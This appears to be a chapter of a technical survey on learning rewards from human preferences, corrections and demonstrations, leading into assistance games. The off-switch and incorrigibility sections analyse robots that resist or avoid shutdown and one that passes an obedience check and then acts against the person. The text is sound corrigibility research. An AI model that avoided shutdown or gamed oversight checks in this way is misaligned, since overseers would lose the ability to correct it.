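A person who never makes mistakes can reveal less than one who does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of mistakes reveals how much more a person values one outcome than another, so comparisons without mistakes reveal only a ranking. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise, with a safe alternative worth 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But a perfectly consistent person asked about outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so their answers don't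 show whether the gamble is worth taking.

### Three options in a circle

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. No rewards can reproduce this pattern, because they would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible.

The fitting procedure still gives an answer. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal rewards predict this overall rate, and because L has a single peak (apart from the arbitrary constant), they are the best fit. The fitted model therefore predicts one half for every pair, as it would for somebody who was indifferent between the options.

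The misfit is easy to find in the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted frequencies. They are 17 percentage points for every pair. A standard test compares the fit with a table that gives each pair its own probability. The test statistic is

2 × (number of comparisons) × [⅔ log(4/3) + ⅓ log(2/3)],

or about 0.113 per comparison. With 12 comparisons of each pair, it already exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for a result that chance would produce 5 percent of the time. With 100 of each pair it is 34. All the ingredients are available once the model has been fitted, but maximising the likelihood does not involve computing the statistic.

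A group's answers can be circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. In a household of three, one member might rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If a random member answers each question, the answers will tend to favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. Giving all three options equal rewards may be a fair compromise for the household, but equal rewards don't match any member's preferences. A larger neural network wouldn't help if it still gave each option a single number. The designer would have to ask who is answering, or let the model score pairs instead of single options.

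### Choosing the next question

Answering questions takes people time and effort, so it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia proposed a way for robots to do this. The robot keeps a posterior over the feature weights and generates two motions for the person to compare. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, so the robot chooses the pair of motions whose comparison should rule out the most.

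*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) calls this maximum volume removal. In a version with the logistic rule, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate. If the products add up to 0.3, the answer has removed 0.7. The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it picks the pair for which the smaller of the two possible removals is largest. Each new question tends to remove less than the ones before, which gives some guarantee for choosing questions one at a time.

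Volume removal has an awkward flaw. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, reports that it often produces pairs of very similar motions. The formula shows why. If the two motions are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer then removes half the volume, which is the best possible score, but the robot learns nothing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends information gain instead:

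information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known.

If the two motions are identical, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. The second term also lowers the gain for questions the person would find hard to answer. Generating questions takes time, so Bıyık and Sadigh select several at once in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).

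Both rules choose questions on which the candidates disagree, and this can go badly wrong if the right candidate is missing. In the cup example, the robot considers only "height" and "laptop", with equal probability and β = 1, and the person cares only about closeness:

| Question | Information gain, in bits | What the person answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 or path 2? | 0.72 | Either, at random |
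| Path 1 or path 3? | 0.41 | Always path 3 |
| Path 2 or path 3? | 0.13 | Always path 3 |

The robot asks about paths 1 and 2. They are equally close to the person, who has no preference and picks one arbitrarily. The robot then becomes 95 percent sure of one objective, because each answer to this question changes the odds by a factor of 20. If it may repeat questions, it will keep asking this one, and its confidence can swing between the two objectives like the posterior for the fair coin. The robot ranks the question about paths 2 and 3 last, although it is the most revealing. Path 3 wins every time, but neither candidate objective gives it more than a 50 percent chance of beating path 2.

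### Training from clips

Sadigh and colleagues used rewards built from a few features. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks, and applied comparisons to simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the network predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
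3. Training adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far. The score of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability.

The researchers used an ensemble, usually of three reward networks, and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The model therefore gives every answer a probability of at least 5 percent, which keeps one mistake from distorting the reward and limits the penalty for an answer that no reward can explain.

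Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, better than the true reward on one driving game, failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
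| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly successful, but confused by changes of background |

The backflip is the most impressive result, since nobody had written a reward for it. It shows that the method can produce a behaviour people recognise, but not that the network has learned what they want. On the robotics tasks, the researchers had a true reward to compare against, but they removed its penalty for large motor forces because a person can't see those forces in a clip. That was sensible for an experiment, but in a real application the person might care about wear on the motors and have no way to express it through clips.

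An agent can learn the wrong objective when comparisons cover too little behaviour. In an experiment with Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent could play. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training helped because people could respond to the agent's new behaviour. Choosing questions by disagreement was less reliable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The researchers describe this rule as a crude approximation to the value of a question.

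They set some answers aside to control the networks' overfitting, keeping the error on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training answers. In the circular example, both errors would be close to log 2, or 0.69, so their ratio would be close to 1 and wouldn't show that both were too high.

### Do people add up rewards?

Researchers who sum the rewards in a clip assume that people judge only what happens during it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

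They propose that people judge *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. Take an agent four steps from a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. Two steps towards the goal leave it two steps away, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it six steps away, for a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret model puts regret into the logistic formula with a minus sign, and gives the clip that approaches the goal a probability of 98 percent.

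To test the idea, they taught people a game about a delivery van, with the rewards expressed in dollars. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Lower error is better here:

| Model of the answers | Average error on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's answers better than the standard model, but neither is very accurate. An error of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of roughly 57 percent. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 or more answers, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. The comparison if anything favored the standard model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers just to help it. Without that batch, its policy was worse than driving at random.

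The regret model has drawbacks too. It assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. It also requires V\* for every reward the machine considers, which means solving a planning problem each time. Knox and colleagues use an approximation to make this practical.

The choice between the models also affects how to interpret a fitted network. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the designer assumes they sum rewards. The two formulas have the same form, so the network can fit the answers perfectly by learning each step's *advantage*, which is minus its regret. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, though the true reward for each is −1. Those scores work well for reaching the goal in the current layout, but if a shorter route opens in the other direction,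 they become wrong even though the true reward is unchanged.

### Learning from a push

A correction starts from the robot's own plan. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, let people improve a proposed path slightly, without having to show the best one. They could choose a better path from a ranked list, move a point along the path on a screen, or take hold of the robot's arm and move it. The robot then updates its weights by

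new w = old w + Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path),

where Φ(path) is the total of each feature along the path. If the correction moved a glass of water away from a laptop, distance from the laptop gets more weight.

Jain and colleagues prove a bound on the robot's average shortfall, the difference in the person's true score between the best path and the one the robot proposed. After T corrections, it is at most proportional to

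1/(α√T) + (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_T)/(αT).

Here α is the fraction of the possible improvement that a correction achieves on average, and each ξ measures how far a correction falls short of that. If the ξs are zero, quadrupling the number of corrections halves the bound. The bound holds even for misleading feedback, because any sequence of corrections satisfies it for some values of α and ξ. But the second term doesn't shrink when feedback is misleading, and the guarantee may be worthless.

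The tests covered 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks, and used experts' ratings of 3,400 paths to judge how well the method ranked paths. It did better than a version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as a perfect demonstration. The features were unusually detailed, recording properties such as whether objects were fragile, sharp, hot or electronic, but a person still had to think of each property in advance.

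Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues applied the idea to physical pushes in 2017. Robots had usually treated a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to the original plan. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the full derivation of an update that treats it as evidence. For a single push it goes as follows:

1. Bend the planned path ζ_R smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. The result, ζ_H, stands for the path the person wanted.
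2. Assume that people choose ζ_H by the Boltzmann rule, but dislike effort. Its probability is then proportional to exp(w · Φ(ζ_H) − λ‖ζ_H − ζ_R‖²).
3. The exact probability requires a sum over every path the person might have wanted. Approximate it using only the neighbourhood of the planned path. The log probability becomes w · [Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)] − λ‖ζ_H − ζ_R‖².
4. Add a bell-shaped prior with variance α around the current weights, ŵ. The effort term doesn't contain w, so the most probable weights maximise w · [Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)] − ‖w − ŵ‖²/(2α).
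5. Set the derivative to zero, which gives Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R) − (w − ŵ)/α = 0. Therefore

w = ŵ + α[Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)].

This is Jain and colleagues' rule with an adjustable step size. The approximation in step 3 makes the rule fast enough to run while the person is still holding the arm, and in simulations it did almost as well as a much slower, more complete calculation. In user studies with a seven-jointed arm, people taught the robot successfully and preferred it to one that didn't learn. But the approximate probability in step 3 can exceed 1, so it can no longer be used to measure how well any weights explain the push.

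Suppose the robot in the cup example begins with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on laptop time, where a positive weight means the person likes the feature. Whenever it plans anything other than path 3, the person pushes it onto path 3. With α = 0.4:

| | Weight on height | Weight on laptop time | Robot's next plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | Path 2 |
| After push 1 | 0 | −0.2 | Path 2 |
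| After push 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Path 1 |
| After push 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Path 3 |

After three pushes, the person is satisfied and stops. The robot's weights describe someone who likes height and the laptop, the same false objective that the margin and maximum entropy methods found. If the fourth path from the previous section becomes available, with a height of 4 and a laptop time of 4, the robot takes it, and the person has to push again. No weights make path 3 the best of the four, so the pushes never end. A person would notice that, but the update treats the hundredth push exactly like the first. (A later variant can ignore a push that the features explain badly.)

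Losey and colleagues instead address the changes that people often make by accident. Someone who pushes a mug towards the table, for example, may also tilt it. They assume that each push is meant to change one feature, and update only the feature that the person most probably meant to change. This reduces unintended learning, but the robot can still only choose from the features it has. They also treat separate pushes as independent evidence, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how one correction relates to the next.

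### One formula for many signals

The idea from Jeon and colleagues that feedback is a choice from a set of options covers all these methods. They call it *reward-rational choice*. Besides the set, C, and the Boltzmann rule, it needs a *grounding*, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C.

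If an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. For comparisons and demonstrations, the option is already a behaviour and needs no translation. Other signals need more thought:

| Signal | Options the person had | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A push | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent by that push |
| An instruction, such as "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they might have given | All the paths that obey it, with equal probability |
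| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| A reward function written by a designer | Every reward they might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

The row on praise reflects studies in which people judged a robot against their expectations instead of on an absolute scale. The row on instructions helps keep a robot from taking instructions too literally. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

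If the signals are independent given the reward, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Even a person's choice to hit the off switch instead of offering a correction is informative, because they could have done either.

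This is a useful way to organise the field, and it makes each method's assumptions easy to see. But combining signals doesn't test those assumptions, because all the probabilities refer to the same candidate rewards. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

### When the robot gets the options wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study errors in the choice set, the options a robot assumes a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapper is the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes bright wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

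The same thing can happen with the cup, even if the robot considers "closeness" as well as "height" and "laptop". Suppose the person wants to avoid the laptop, but an open cupboard door blocks path 2. They take path 3, which is near the laptop for less time than path 1. A robot that knows about the door gives "closeness" 55 percent and "laptop" 42 percent, so it can tell it needs more evidence. A robot that assumes path 2 was available gives "closeness" 85 percent. This error comes only from the wrong set of paths, because the robot's list included the right objective and its model of how people choose was correct.

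Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse a robot performs when it is wrong about which routes a person could have chosen. In small grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach, they gave a simulated person and a robot different sets of possible routes. They then compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved if it had known the person's real set. The true reward was always among the candidates the robot considered. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, and some mismatches slightly improved performance on average.

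One type was much worse, with an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, against averages of at most 0.23 for the others. In this type, the robot's list of routes included the best one, which the person couldn't actually take, and left out some that the person could. For example, the person might have two bad routes and choose the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is better, the choice looks like the worst one, and the robot infers that the person likes lava.

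They suggest giving the robot a generous set of options, because that makes the worst case less likely. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the peanut robot's set was too generous. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "end". The robot also allowed for routes that stopped elsewhere, and lost 0.67 as a result.

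A robot can easily detect the mistake when a person does something not on its list, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe policy. If the choice is on the list, as in all the cases above, the standard calculation does not reveal the mistake.

### Realizability in 2026

Recent theory still assumes that the right reward is among the candidates. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a machine that can't fully observe the situation and has to estimate it. They call this assumption "preference realizability". It requires a true weight vector, μ\*, for which the probability of each answer is exactly σ(φ · μ\*), where φ is the difference in feature totals between the two behaviours. The assumption constrains both the hypothesis space and the behavioural model, and it rules out circular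 preferences.

Their bound on the error in the weights has two parts, one from having few comparisons and one from misjudging the situation. More comparisons shrink only the first. For rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, they propose adding an approximation error and carrying it through to the final bound. Abbeel and Ng made a similar allowance in 2004. The added term keeps the theorem correct for these rewards, but using the bound requires knowing how large the approximation error is, which the theorem doesn't estimate.

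Applied work also still uses the Bradley–Terry model, including in the reward models behind many language models. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits it to comparisons between clips of robot navigation, and notes that these comparisons do not uniquely determine the reward of each step. Its method therefore also collects people's reasons for their preferences, and trains the network to predict both. A designer could learn about a missing feature from a reason such as "too close to me", if the labels people can choose from include that reason.

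In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) call the Bradley–Terry model limiting and don't assume that anyone knows the right features. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they work out a short list of features for a task such as setting pandemic restrictions. The system then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, each described only by its feature values, and learns feature weights from preferences between them. On pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving, the resulting rewards agreed with the true ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly.

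Two language models may well suggest closeness as a feature when a designer has not thought of it. If they don't, the comparisons can't reveal the omission, because the invented outcomes contain only the listed features.

For answers without noise, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a method that can show when no weights fit the answers. It looks for weights that score the preferred outcome in every pair at least ε higher than the other, where ε is positive. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, adding the three requirements gives 0 ≥ 3ε, which is impossible, so no weights fit. Afriat's test rejects a shopper's inconsistent choices in the same way. The drawback is that one careless answer can also rule out all weights.

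## Machines that act on an uncertain objective, 2016 to 2026

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine that can learn nothing more about a person's objective should follow the best policy for the average of its candidate objectives. If the machine can still learn, it can also ask, wait, or avoid actions that would be terrible under some of the candidates. From 2016, a group at Berkeley that included Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that uncertainty is useful for safety, because a machine that doesn't know exactly what a person wants can benefit from being corrected.

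### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, often shortened to CIRL. Later work usually calls it an *assistance game*. It changes the Markov decision process in four ways:

- there are two players, a person and a robot, and the next state depends on what both do;
- the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants;
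- the person knows θ, while the robot knows only a prior over the possible values, Θ;
- both players receive the same reward.

The robot's fixed goal is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the shared reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot. The robot's policy needs only the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

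Θ is the hypothesis space. By definition, the person's θ is drawn from the robot's own prior, so the game assumes realizability, meaning that the hypothesis space contains the person's true objective.

### Why teaching differs from demonstrating

Earlier methods assumed that a demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating this way can be a poor way to teach, using an example in which a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

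Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. So making one of each is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

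The same effect appeared when a simulated person steered a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited other good areas, and the robot performed better afterwards, even though it still interpreted the demonstration as expert behaviour. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to depart from the usual behavioural model on purpose.

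Finding the best pair of policies for the person and the robot is computationally hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the person be rational. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the person taught and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

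A robot that doesn't expect teaching can be impossible to correct, even when the right objective is on its list. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns building one of two block shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape, an L, can take its next block at the side or on top. If the robot's prior for the wanted shape is b, a block at the side raises it to at most

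2b / (1 + b),

however rational the robot assumes the person to be. The 2 arises because somebody building the L would choose the side only half the time. If b is 0.25, the posterior is 0.4, so the robot carries on with the L. Putting the block on top would only confirm the L, so the person has no way to stop it.

They solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses blocks with its reaction in mind. Somebody who wanted the L would have put the block on top, which points only to the L, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. This lets the person convey any objective on the robot's list in one move. It doesn't help if the objective isn't on the list, and the analysis leaves out moves that are very unlikely under every candidate objective.

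### The written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function may be thinking only of the situations in which the robot will be tested. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward.

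Let w̃ be the written weights and w the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot collects when it optimises w̃ in the training environment. The designer follows a Boltzmann rule over rewards they could have written, so

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all those possible written rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w).

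Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses only a sample of these rewards. In another, the robot computes how it would behave in training under w̃, then runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. Its designer forgets that lava exists. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test map includes 5 percent lava. Because the training map has no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight then cancels out of the formula, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight equals its prior. The robot therefore remains unsure of lava's true weight, even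 if the written reward sets it to zero.

To benefit from this uncertainty, the robot has to plan differently, since following the average reward would ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the path that maximises

the sum, over all steps t, of the smallest value of wᵢ · φ(s_t).

The robot scores each step by the lowest reward that any sampled reward function gives it, so it avoids terrain where some plausible reward is very low.

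When a robot plans for the worst case, subtracting the same feature values from every option can change which one it picks, even though the ranking under each single reward stays the same. This doesn't happen when it plans for the average. If the designer shifts the features so that one action scores zero under every reward, the robot picks that action unless another beats it under all the sampled rewards. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so the robot needs a sensible reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the average features from training worked best as that reference point.

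When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often did not. The harder tests had no such feature. Each type of terrain instead produced 50 numbers with its own typical values, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still did better than the literal one, because some rewards that fitted the training terrain gave lava's unfamiliar readings a low score. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then be labelled as target.

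In the cup example, the method needs the robot to have a feature for closeness. Suppose the designer tests the robot in an empty kitchen and sets a penalty of 1 per unit of laptop time and none for height, and the robot treats both weights as certain. The test gives no information about the weight on closeness, which could be anything from 0 to 1. When somebody sits down at the table, the worst-case penalties for the three paths are 6, 3 and 2, so a robot with the feature takes path 3, as the person would. A robot without it doesn't account for closeness and takes path 2.

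Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, saying the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Describing terrain only by its red, green and blue values, they say, would probably make such an approximation impossible. They also note that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) follows that suggestion, but its method still needs a prior over a chosen space of true rewards.

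### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep its off switch from being used, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when uncertainty removes that reason. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It knows only a probability distribution for U, and has three options:

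- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), the value with every loss replaced by zero. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the amount by which this exceeds the better of the other two options:

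Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If acting looks better than switching off, Δ equals the average loss that the person would prevent. Otherwise, it is the average gain the robot would miss by switching itself off. Neither can be negative, so deferring to a rational person is never worse on average, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. This follows from a general result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

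Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. One robot knows this, and another has wrongly excluded the bad case:

| Option | Value expected by the robot that considers both cases | Value expected by the robot that excludes the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | 0.6 | 1 |
| Defer to a person who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time | 0.55 | 0.95 |

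The middle column also gives the true averages. Deferring to a rational person adds 0.4 for the robot that considers both cases but nothing for the other robot, so any doubt about the person's judgment gives the other robot a reason to bypass them. If the person is wrong 5 percent of the time, that robot acts at once and earns 0.2 on average, instead of the 0.55 it would earn by deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this, that a robot certain of U has no reason to avoid its off switch only if the person is perfectly rational. Sometimes it should resist. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child a big red button. For a person who follows the Boltzmann rule and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

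Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of the person to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

Responsiveness is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The only positive term in the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as its uncertainty shrinks. That is desirable if the robot has learned the right objective, but its posterior can also narrow around a wrong one, and the incentive then disappears in the same way.

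In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options, so the designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. The game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that in a longer game, switching off deprives the robot of its chance to learn and act later.

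In the cup example, the robot lacks this incentive even before it has learned anything. Suppose it is about to take path 2, and the person can veto that choice and get path 3 instead. As before, path 3 scores no higher than path 2 under either "height" or "laptop", so the robot has no reason to wait, although the person would be worse off by 3 if it went ahead.

### Orders that the robot cannot explain

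The off-switch game doesn't specify where the robot's uncertainty comes from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person orders an action at each step, and the robot uses the order to update its estimate of the person's feature weights, then takes the best action under that estimate. If its model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that acts on its posterior mean gets more reward on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to obey only the good orders.

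Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong features in simulations with ten actions per step. A robot with superfluous features was more obedient than one with the right features, and still learned to outperform a blindly obedient robot. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had followed orders. They conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model.

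The simplest cause of disobedience is an order to take an action that is not the single best choice under any candidate objective. For example, if three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no feature weights make the middle one the single best choice. A robot that always optimises its estimate of the objective would never prefer that action to both of the others, however often the person ordered it.

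They propose a check based on the first order. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the order most probable, should obey a first order whenever some candidate makes it the best action. The check works as follows:

1. Obey every order for a trial period. Milli and colleagues used ten orders.
2. For each order, estimate the weights from that order alone, and see whether they would have led the robot to the same action.
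3. If the share of matches is close to 1, start acting on the combined estimate. Otherwise, keep obeying.

In simulations, the check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did not reduce it in the long run when none were missing. The check also works if the robot has the wrong value of β, which affects only the scale of the estimated weights.

Whether the cup example passes the test depends on the version of the robot. The robot that considers only "height" and "laptop" interprets an order to take path 3 as evidence for "laptop", and would itself have taken path 2. It scores zero out of ten and correctly remains obedient. If the weights can take either sign, the robot scores ten out of ten because it again wrongly infers that the person likes height and the laptop. It would then take the fourth path from earlier even if the person ordered path 3.

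### A sign error and a shutdown button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

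The faulty robot is uncertain about θ but prefers the risky action for either value, so no order changes its choice. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 the person loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever they do. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it.

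The off-switch theorem still holds, but this robot doesn't meet its conditions, since its posterior comes from the wrong reward function. Carey considers several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Force the robot to shut down when told to | The person can order the safe action, then shutdown if the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | The faulty robot avoids it, and the expected value is negative again |
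| Add a large reward for shutting down | Even a robot with the correct reward function shuts down, so it achieves nothing |
| Pay the robot whatever it would have earned had it not shut down | Works if avoiding the button has a small cost, and fails if it has a small benefit |

Milli and colleagues' check can fail too. In Carey's example, a robot records a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person always chooses the better one, so the robot predicts every choice correctly and passes. It then takes over and always performs the worse one. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

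### Can a broader prior restore the incentive?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that these robots' priors were too narrow. A designer who allowed for both signs, or added more features, would restore the robots' incentive to defer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* says that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others, and that Carey's objection didn't lead people to abandon the framework.

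The off-switch example shows that a broader prior, one that gives a little weight to disasters, can be a protection if the robot also believes that the person can recognise them. Suppose the robot gives the bad case a probability p below one half, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is worth 1 − p − e and acting is worth 1 − 2p, so the robot defers when e is less than p. At p = 0.01, it defers only to somebody who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the bad outcome is worth −50 instead of −1, the robot defers at the same p even when the person is wrong a third of the time.

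Carey answers that the prior would have to cover everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Approximations would be needed, and each could introduce a mistake. This seems a valid objection to relying on the prior alone, but it isn't a reason to keep the prior narrow, since Milli and colleagues' results suggest that a few unnecessary features do little harm.

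*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the more basic assumption that a person has a utility function to infer. There may be none if, as some philosophers hold, certain values can't be compared on a single scale. Uncertainty over utility functions doesn't cover that possibility, however many functions are included.

### Building houses in Minecraft

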